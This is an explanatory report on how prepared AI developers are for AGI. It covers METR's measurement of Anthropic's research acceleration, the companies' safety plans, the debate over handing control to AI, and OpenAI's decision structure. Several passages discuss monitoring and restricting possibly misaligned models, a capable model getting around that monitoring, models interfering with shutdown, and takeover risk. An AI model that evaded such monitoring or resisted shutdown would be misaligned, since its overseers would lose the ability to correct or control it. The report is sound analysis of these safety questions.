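# Are AI developers prepared for AGI? Company plans, the executives in charge, and the evidence

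## What being prepared for AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explicitly aims to build it, and several competitors have similar goals. To be prepared for AGI, these companies and society would need measures in place before it exists, including ways to control it and arrangements for the people whose work it takes over.

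AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, a program that answered every question correctly but needed a person to direct each step would not count. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of AI progress in 2023 that differs from the five-step scale OpenAI later adopted, and Fortune (2024) attributed part of the difficulty of defining AGI to the lack of an accepted definition of intelligence. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The label matters less for preparation than one might expect, because a system could be dangerous in one field, or put many people out of work, well before it met anyone's definition.

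Some related terms avoid the problem by describing AI's effects or level of ability. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

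Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the phrase strictly, for a system that designs and builds its successor with no human intervention. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, meant something looser in a September 2026 essay quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". Anthropic had not reached the strict version by October 2026, though the looser one was already under way there.

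### Ready now, and on track to be ready

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior advisor for AGI readiness until his departure in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024), roughly defined readiness as a company or society being prepared to develop, deploy and govern "increasingly capable AI systems" in a way that is safe, secure and beneficial. This standard rises as systems become more capable, because safeguards that are adequate for a chatbot may be useless for a system that can break into computer networks.

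When he left OpenAI, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left open the separate question of whether the company and the world were on track to be ready at the relevant time, though he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

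A company can be on track to be ready for AGI without being ready now. Suppose that on January 1, 2027, a company cannot protect its models from the hackers of a major government. Its engineers will finish that protection in September, and it expects to train the first model that needs it in December. In January the company is not ready, but it is on track, with three months to spare. If the model arrives in June instead, the company will be three months late even though its engineers kept to their schedule.

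Anthropic faced a deadline of this kind in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By the time it reached that threshold, it planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. By November, it said in the papers for its stock market listing that it had, and was evaluating the implications.

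A company that says it is on track is forecasting both when the safeguard will work and when the capability will arrive. It can be wrong about either, and outsiders can do little to refute it before the date comes. They can check whether it has met any interim deadlines it published.

### Questions the evidence can answer

Brundage's definition is too broad to check as it stands. Five narrower questions cover most of it.

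1. Can the company control and secure its systems? Control means that a model stays within the limits its developer sets, including during hours of unsupervised work. Security is mainly protection against theft, since anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run it without the developer's safeguards.

2. Does someone have the authority to stop? A job title is weak evidence of this. A training run or release that somebody actually halted, at a cost to the company, is much better evidence. It also matters what the company has promised. Under a unilateral pause commitment it stops when safeguards are inadequate, whatever competitors do; under a conditional one it stops only if they stop too, or only if it is ahead.

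3. Are staff and users psychologically prepared? Employees may have to make grave decisions under commercial pressure while their own work passes to machines. Users may come to rely on a system emotionally, and the company can change or withdraw it.

4. Is there a plan for lost work and concentrated gains? A system that met OpenAI's definition would outperform people at most of what they do for pay, and the income would go first to its owners. The sums are already large: The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026) cited reports that the listing could value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion or $2 trillion.

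5. Do law and corporate form support the promises? Some developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. How much that is worth depends on who can enforce it. Outsiders also need to see enough to know when a company has broken a promise, which is the argument for embedded evaluators: assessors with continuing access inside a company, where ordinary testers get only a finished model.

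A company could do well on the first two and have nothing to offer on the fourth. No company can settle the last two alone, because governments set employment policy and run the courts.

### Capability and forecasts in late 2026

The strongest models of November 2026 are close in capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Progress had sped up before any of these models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Outsiders had no view of the models that companies keep for their own use.

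METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) supplied one on November 5. It is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it is funded mainly by philanthropy and accepts free computing credits, but no payment, from AI companies. From August 12 to October 29, its researchers examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews with key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

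They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The range is wide, but any speedup within it matters to whether a company is on track. A company that had planned its safeguards around two more years of growth at the old pace would instead have about eighteen months at 1.3 times that pace, twelve at double and eight at triple.

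METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of AI, a number METR called very uncertain. The AI worked mostly as an assistant. Staff told METR that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although they saw early signs of this. METR found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of these limits had changed several times during the study and it was not confident in the result.

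Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

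The redactions also weaken the best reply to METR's critics. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one model in the series, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. By his account, after allowing for that jump, the scores show progress at only about 1.4 times the old rate. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered that the scores were never the main reason for METR's conclusion. 80,000 Hours, which reports the exchange, notes that almost every variant of METR's analysis still gave a figure near two. Shlegeris may well be right, but nobody outside can read the evidence he appeals to. It seems safest to treat the factor of two as an informed judgment, and to treat as well supported only the broader claim that progress is faster than before and that AI is a large part of the cause.

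Benchmark scores also may not reflect how well AI does real work. Software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed a well-known coding benchmark's tests, according to a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notas de investigación*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI to argue that real research tasks are messier than test problems. He also argues that the length of task AI can reliably finish at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. He had little comparable data from Anthropic. METR's headline estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so he and METR could both be right.

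Forecasts differ. After METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, took as his baseline a runaway acceleration of AI research in 2027, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both in *AI #194*. Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gave less than even odds that AI able to automate AI research fully would exist in 2027, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. A simple model that METR's Thomas Kwa had published in February projected 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. These forecasts concern different events, and none is for AGI as OpenAI defines it. A company's plan is inadequate if it works only if AGI takes until 2032,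 or if it exhausts the company's staff and money on the assumption that AGI will arrive next year.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Nearly everything known about readiness comes from people with a stake in it or from outsiders with a partial view. A small example is Anthropic's August report on its own risks, in which the company wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The company's statement was accurate, but METR judged that the public report overall understated the acceleration. People can misjudge their own performance even when they have no motive to. In a METR trial of early-2025 tools, software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. METR therefore gave little weight to the Anthropic staff who said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

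Outside review can catch weak reasoning without settling whether the conclusion is true. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Legal filings are useful because a company can face liability for false statements in them, but they need careful reading. Anthropic's prospectus showed a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that most of the loss reflected the rising value of notes convertible into Anthropic's stock, and the company's cash flow was positive. He also thought the prospectus played down the danger of the technology, though it lists that danger among the risks.

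| Kind of evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Published plans, commitments and company statements | What a company intends, and what it later changes | The company is self-interested and chooses what to mention |
| Testimony of current and former staff | How decisions work inside | Departing staff are self-selected; those who stay may fear for their jobs or shares |
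| Surveys and user studies | How people use AI and how it affects them | People misjudge their own productivity and feelings |
| Outside grades, such as the AI Safety Index | How companies compare on one scale | Graders see only what companies disclose |
| Investigations with inside access | Facts that no company publishes | The company sets the limits of access and may redact the findings |
| Incident reports | Whether safeguards held in practice | A company may miss an incident or leave it unreported |
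| Economic research | Measured effects on jobs, pay and output | Data lag behind the newest systems |
| Legal documents | Duties, ownership and risks that a company acknowledges | Standard wording can hide what matters, and accounting rules can distort the figures |
| Lobbying records | Which laws a company spent money to influence | They seldom reveal what the company asked for in private |

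## The plans companies have published

OpenAI's first plan for AGI, the OpenAI Charter of 2018, contains a more specific promise than either of the company's general plans of 2026. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another developer and start assisting it if that developer was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical example of "close". It left the details to case-by-case agreements and would judge for itself whether the other developer's values were good enough.

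Such a situation no longer looked unlikely by late 2026, when Anthropic's strongest public model was slightly ahead of OpenAI's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not repeat the promise in either of the 2026 plans.

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman had written mostly about pace. He wanted to release gradually stronger systems so that society could adjust to each one. He wrote that a slow step from the first AGI to more powerful successors would be easier to make safe, and that many at OpenAI thought it safest for the first AGI to come soon. He also wrote that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training a new system, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power, but he did not say how anyone would recognize that point.

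### OpenAI's two plans of 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five principles that now guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Most are too general for anyone to show that OpenAI had broken them. Under democratization, for example, Altman writes that democratic processes, not the labs alone, should settle key decisions about AI, but he names no decision that OpenAI would give up.

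Altman is more concrete about resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand what AI makes possible. A very capable model might help someone create a new pathogen, and no single developer can defend against that, so he wants countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He also wants to use models to repair widely shared software before attackers find the flaws. He expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further, which is close to a stopping rule. But he gives no measurement for identifying such a period, so one could occur without outsiders being able to show that it had.

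Adaptability means that OpenAI may change its principles. Altman promises to be open about when, how and why it does so, which outsiders could at least check. He says one possible change is that the company might at times give users less freedom in exchange for more resilience.

In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, turned from principles to goals in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They want to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy while spreading the gains, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They give a date only for the automated researcher. Their "internal belief" is that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its own staff. Because they write "may" and give no percentage, it will be hard to tell in March 2028 whether the forecast came true.

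Altman and Pachocki justify automating research by pointing to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. They think human researchers cannot make enough progress on this problem without help from AI. They also expect AI-run research to determine the overall pace of AI progress within a few years. Automating research would therefore speed up both the danger and the work on preventing it, so the plan succeeds only if the safety work keeps up. They do not explain why it would. Three months later, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Pachocki was warning that alignment was not keeping pace with capabilities and that developers were quickly losing the ability to monitor their models.

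Altman and Pachocki want an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown if safety work falls behind. They say it should exist "ultimately", but do not say what OpenAI would do if a slowdown were needed before then. They also reject automating everything, which they write would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and say people should go on deciding what is worth doing.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

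Anthropic has spread its plan over several documents, some of which report measurements more than plans. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), the company reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. By September the share was above 90%, according to the stock market filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Anthropic also told investors that each new version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next.

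Anthropic's commitments are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it introduced in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The roadmap lists public goals that the company reports progress against but does not treat as binding. It includes the threshold of two years' progress in one year, which Anthropic says it has now reached. This threshold is more useful to outsiders than OpenAI's unspecified "periods" because it gives a rate of progress they can try to measure.

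Anthropic also wrote in early November that it did not expect Claude could safely build successive frontier models with full autonomy and without "meaningful human supervision or understanding". It is hard to say what counts as "meaningful". Suppose Claude proposes a thousand changes to a training run, and a team approves them all but understands only fifty. The team has formally supervised the run, but it would not notice if one of the other 950 changes made the next model harder to control. As the Straits Times points out, Amodei has not said how much supervision would be enough.

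Research of this kind happens inside the company, often with unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy has no binding provisions on internal use.

Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's safety leads, said in September that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to ensure that a system well beyond human ability would obey its creators. He said the risk of disobedience from current models was low. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports his remarks, which are more candid than the companies' formal plans.

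Google DeepMind has published the most detailed technical plan of the three. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues focus on misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. They propose two lines of defense against misalignment.

The first is to train the model well. This becomes difficult once a model produces work that its trainers cannot judge, such as a long mathematical proof or a large program. The proposed solution is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work. For example, one copy of a model might search for errors in another copy's answer, so that a person only has to decide whether each alleged error is real.

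The second line of defense is meant for the case where training has failed to align the model. The developer restricts what the model can reach, monitors what it does and blocks suspicious actions, as a company would with an employee who might be a spy. This approach addresses failed alignment more directly than either competitor's general plan does. But a sufficiently capable model might find a way around the monitoring, so it is unclear how long this defense would work.

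Shah and colleagues also state their assumptions, including that capabilities will grow roughly in step with the computing power and research effort that go into them, without large sudden jumps. If so, developers can test safeguards on weaker models and improve them as they go. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, similarly argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that safeguards can evolve incrementally along with the models. Even if the assumption holds, staff could have too little time to notice problems at each step. If AI did the research, several small steps that once took two years might take four months. Shah and colleagues recognize this and suggest that AI might take over more of the safety research as well.

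All three companies thus expect to use AI systems to help solve alignment before they know that those systems are aligned. Amodei writes that AI is very valuable for alignment research, but that people may not be able to trust its work. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on safety at OpenAI, went further in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025). He claimed, deliberately without caveats, that an "AI scientist" will not solve AI safety. Amplified oversight helps when checking an answer is easier than producing it, but it helps less with questions such as whether a model would behave well in an untested situation.

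Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very capable at AI research. The 2025 technical plan does not cover what Google would do with AGI.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

The other developers have published less. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that he wanted to give people superintelligence to use for their own goals. He contrasted this with developers who would direct it centrally toward automating all valuable work. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on November 22, 2026, that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. He questioned the assumption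 that superintelligence is inevitable and said that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path". He did not say what Meta would do differently.

xAI published a risk management framework in 2025 that covers malicious use and loss of control and relies heavily on benchmark scores. Its founder, Elon Musk, has long predicted that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence. He has also backed technology that would connect human brains to computers so that people could keep some advantage.

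Alibaba has been unusually explicit among Chinese developers about its long-term goal. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point, and described a later stage in which AI improves itself and surpasses people. He used the speech largely to argue for building the computing infrastructure. DeepSeek also names AGI as its goal, but has mostly published models and technical reports.

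### The three leaders compared

All three leading companies set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, so the table covers only what their broader plans and statements add. The entry on who decides at OpenAI comes from the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a lecture series by Paul Christiano, who sits on the committee that entry refers to.

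| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What event triggers a change of course? | No defined event in 2026; Altman expects "periods" of working with others before going further | AI that fits two years of progress into one; Anthropic says it has passed this point | None beyond the framework's thresholds |
| Who decides? | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board governs safety practices; Altman wants democratic processes for key decisions | Company leaders, for its own models; Amodei wants society and governments to decide many wider questions | The technical plan names no one; an internal AGI Safety Council makes recommendations |
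| What happens if alignment fails? | An international organization, still to be created, coordinates a slowdown | No plan yet for a superhuman system, according to Hubinger | Staff restrict and monitor the model as they would an untrusted insider |
| How do people supervise AI-run research? | Researchers work alongside AI and keep it "steerable" and "accountable" | People keep "meaningful" supervision or understanding; the company monitors its own AI development | Safety reviews cover large-scale internal use of models strong at AI research; AI helps people check AI |
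| What does the company do once it has AGI? | It gives everyone a personal AGI, and society decides the path "collectively" | Democratic institutions govern, with AI as an aid to citizens | The technical plan gives no answer |

The gaps in these plans are stronger evidence of how prepared the companies are than the promises, because a company with a convincing answer would usually want customers, regulators and recruits to see it. OpenAI's leaders do not say how they would slow down without an international organization, most likely because they have not decided. Security is one exception, since no sensible company would publish the details of how it protects its models from theft.

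Companies can change their published plans, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have left themselves room to do so. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, and Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. A company that keeps its commitments could also fail because its methods do not work. Shah and colleagues may have chosen the right two lines of defense, but only experiments on real models can show whether either one works. Published plans do give outsiders something to test. In 2026, they could compare METR's measurements of research speed with a numerical threshold that Anthropic had chosen itself.

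### The dispute over handing control to AI

None of these plans goes far beyond the arrival of AGI, and in late 2026 this gap became the subject of a public dispute. Critics use the word "handoverism" for the intention to let AI systems eventually take charge of society. Mowshowitz argues that the companies have either this plan or no plan at all. He builds on an argument by Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team and previously advised the White House on AI. Both men oppose a handover. Ball made his case in a Harvard lecture on October 22 and then in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's blog Intelligence Age. When the blog began, Ball (2026) explained in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that its posts give their writers' opinions and not the company's positions.

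Ball asks his audience to imagine a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and manufacture its products, all better than competitors' staff can, even with AI help. People at such a company would only slow it down. This premise requires an AI working alone to do better than a person working with AI, which is harder than outperforming a person without AI. If a person still catches some of the AI's mistakes, or knows something it does not, the owners have a reason to keep that person.

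Ball argues that competition pushes one company after another to give up human management, because owners who insist on human managers lose business to owners who do not. People lose control of commerce even though nobody decided that they should. Markets may then come to serve machines' demands as much as people's, or more. A law requiring human managers everywhere would weaken this pressure, because no company would lose ground to its competitors by obeying. But the law would have to bind foreign companies too, and the reward for evading it would grow as AI improved.

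Ball expects political power to follow economic power, since people whose work nobody needs have less leverage over employers and governments. He allows that machines that valued people highly might share great wealth with them, or that a few people might gain extraordinary power over everyone else. In either case, humanity would no longer direct events. He calls the expectation that this will happen the "silent consensus" because, in his experience, people in the industry whisper it or leave it unsaid.

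Mowshowitz also thinks that every arrangement he knows of for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI would either involve something worse than a handover or collapse. The only exception he accepts is not building superintelligence. The companies are trying to build it, so he concludes that they are heading for a handover whether or not they want one. In his weekly survey, he writes that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He says most of the companies' leaders know that people would hate a handover but have nothing better to offer, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that people and the new AI systems will work something out together.

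This last premise is the hardest to establish. Mowshowitz has not found a stable arrangement, but that does not show that none exists. Still, the companies are proposing to build superintelligence, so it is reasonable to expect them to describe at least one such arrangement. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon gave Mowshowitz some support, observing that organizations of every kind, whatever their original goals, end up bringing AI about faster and giving more of themselves over to it.

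The company researchers who replied rejected handover as a goal. According to Mowshowitz, Leike denied that the silent consensus existed and disavowed it. But Leike's published case for improving safeguards step by step concerns a different danger from the one Ball describes. Ball's imaginary company loses its human managers because its AI systems do exactly what the owners ask, so better alignment would not keep the managers in place and might make owners more willing to let them go.

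Barak described more of a mechanism. According to Mowshowitz, he proposes that people use AI to monitor and control other AI, and keep well-aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones to hold the latter below the level at which they could endanger the world. This fits Barak's 2025 claims that detecting bad behavior matters more than preventing it and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He also described alignment that year as robust and reasonable compliance rather than love of humanity, so the systems he has in mind would follow instructions and not rule on people's behalf.

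Barak does not think the world is on course to achieve this, and says that on the current path people would quickly lose control. Mowshowitz agrees and praises the post, but he points out that the proposal depends on capping the rate of AI progress, and that Barak knows of no good way to set or enforce such a cap. Barak has described conditions under which people could stay in charge, which is more than most participants in the dispute have done, but he has not shown how any company would bring them about.

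Amodei gave the longest reply, after an Axios article in late November described a view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. He called it absurd to say he wanted to give up human free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it is faster and more effective than democracy. In his view, efficiency would not justify giving up self-government even if they were right, and the same objection applies "word for word" to government by AI. His argument is about legitimacy, so it would hold even if AI made better decisions than people.

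He then distinguished AI governing the world from AI doing tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He thinks automating such tasks is often worthwhile. But he also said society might limit AI's role in building its successors, or slow some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt, and that people might prefer to do some work themselves.

The Straits Times report contrasts this reply with some of Amodei's earlier remarks. In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, he spoke of wanting to "turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake. That is compatible with his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving. His prediction in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around" is harder to reconcile with it. He was forecasting, not recommending, but someone who predicts that outcome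 and opposes it should explain how to prevent it. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to an exception was a slide in a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which Mowshowitz doubted had gone through full corporate approval. He complained that he could not tell what "democratic control" would mean in practice.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but much less clear for an institution. A ministry might first ask an AI system to summarize public comments on a proposed rule, then to draft the rule, and later to recommend which of several drafts to adopt. If officials come to accept nearly every recommendation because they can no longer follow the reasoning, the AI is in effect governing, even though each request was for help with a task. Ball describes how competition might push institutions toward this outcome, and Amodei has not said what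 would stop them before they reach it.

Like him, his competitors reject a handover but have not published a procedure for avoiding one. Altman said in November that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch", and Wang made a similar point in his post. Amodei complained about unnamed chief executives who say AI should be "just a tool" but don't build their products any differently.

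Ball proposed remedies at Harvard, according to *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a critical account in The Harvard Salient. He suggested that developers stop creating the kinds of systems most likely to cause the problem, that AI systems have clearer limits on what they may do, and that only a trusted few have access to information about AI. He also raised the possibility of nationalizing the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct prohibition, which he feared would drive development underground. The reviewer objected that this would leave a handful of companies, presumably including Ball's employer, with a monopoly. The objection has force, because Altman presents wide distribution of AI as OpenAI's main protection against concentrated power, and Ball's remedies would make distribution narrower.

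Some writers outside the companies openly defend a handover. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for handing off to AI systems that reflect carefully on philosophical questions. Its author thinks such systems would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe. The author answers the objection that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that far more beings might be disenfranchised without a handoff, since future digital minds could have no rights. One proposed method is to give AI systems basic political rights. The argument depends on people being able to tell a wise AI from one that had learned to sound wise, which is a form of the alignment problem.

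In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a much more detailed plan that also ends in a transfer of control. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarizes its timetable. In 2029 the United States and China agree to pause the development of new models, while people keep using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages further development and holds AI at the level of top human experts until the end of the 2030s. In the last years of that period, researchers perfect methods for training honest systems and verifying that they are safe. Only from 2040, and only if those methods have worked, do governments let AI advance to superintelligence and begin to give it control of infrastructure and armed forces. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. Unlike the companies' plans, it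 specifies when control would pass to AI and what conditions must be met first. It also depends from the start on a treaty, which only governments can sign.

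## Strategy officers and the other executives in charge

No single executive at OpenAI is responsible for preparing for AGI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, comes closest, because his departments cover law, policy and risk. But he does not run the staff who test models for dangerous abilities, and under OpenAI's written rules, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model.

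Stanford Law School's *Jason Kwon*, a short conference biography, lists his responsibilities as policy, legal affairs, risk, social impact research, personnel and international work. A biography from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance adds marketing and communications but omits personnel. Neither defines "risk". At most companies it would mean lawsuits, fraud and trouble with regulators, and it may mean little more than that here. Kwon is a lawyer who once worked as a software engineer and product manager.

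Constantin (2026), in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*, reports that Jill Hazelbaker, Uber's president, will take over communications and the work of building public trust at OpenAI in early December 2026. She will report to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, had run the communications team since its previous chief left in January.

Kwon's public remarks on strategy have mostly been about what OpenAI needs to grow. In *OpenAI CSO Jason Kwon*, a Summation podcast interview, he discussed shortages of computing power and electricity, the gap between users' expectations and what AI can do, and competition between countries.

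Dean Ball's Strategic Futures team, which was formed in July 2026 and reports to Kwon, is the part of Kwon's portfolio most clearly about AGI. Ball described its work in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The small team covers catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, effects on the labor market, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. It works on both proposals for legislation and OpenAI's internal governance. Ball took the job because he expects the developers themselves to shape some of the most important decisions about governing AI, and he thought he could not develop his ideas further from outside.

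### Risk and advocacy under one executive

A company's lobbyists want to tell legislators that its products need only light regulation, while its risk staff must be free to write that the products are dangerous. If both groups report to the same executive, that person can settle a disagreement between them before the chief executive or the board hears of it. The problem is worse if the same executive also controls the legal department, because a written warning can later become evidence in a lawsuit.

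According to The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, OpenAI for years required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. The public learned of this in 2024 only because Daniel Kokotajlo, who was leaving the company, refused to sign. Such agreements stop the people who know most about a company's risks from discussing them.

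Kwon's portfolio is badly designed by the standard set for banks, which have faced a similar problem. In 2015, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, advised that a large bank's chief risk officer should not hold another senior management post and should have direct access to the board.

The best reply is that a specialist who only warns is easy to ignore. An executive who runs the legal department can delay a contract, and one who runs policy can publicly commit the company to a rule it would be embarrassed to break. Both will probably be present when the company sets its budget. A small team like Ball's may also write better laws if it knows from the inside how a developer works, but it may equally be tempted to propose laws that OpenAI already complies with.

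The two arguments are hard to test because there is no clear public case in which Kwon softened a finding about risk to suit a lobbying position, or used his seniority to make such a finding count. He signed OpenAI's letter formally opposing SB 1047, a California bill that the Obsolete Newsletter calls the first major binding AI safety bill in the United States. But the letter argued that such rules should be federal, which someone who took the risks seriously could also believe. He has also testified for OpenAI in Australia. In a 2025 dispute over whether OpenAI's economic research was turning into advocacy, he told staff that a company that puts AI into the world should build solutions as well as raise problems. That is a reasonable view for a strategist, but it could discourage a researcher who has found a problem with no solution.

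The job's design therefore creates a conflict of interest, but there is little evidence so far that it has caused harm. The conflict is also narrower than the word "risk" suggests, because the staff who test models report to other executives. It matters most for the questions given to Ball's team, which helps decide what OpenAI asks of both governments and itself.

### Who can hold back a model at OpenAI

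OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who makes decisions about models that might cause severe harm. By its definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The central body is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development of a model that crosses a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model would cross one of these thresholds if it sped up OpenAI's research so much that an improvement that took five months in 2024 took one, and this pace lasted for several months. Staff compile their test results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership",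 meaning the chief executive or a person he designates, can accept or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board can review that decision and, where necessary, the board can reverse it.

The group cannot block a decision by itself. Leadership can decide without its participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Even a formal veto would be weak, because a chief executive who disliked how the group used it could appoint different members the next year.

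The group has some smaller powers. It decides whether the framework applies to a model in unclear cases, and it can ask for deeper testing. Employees can request a summary of its recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information. If Altman overruled the group, some of his staff could find out, and given what happened in 2024, he would have to expect that the news might become public.

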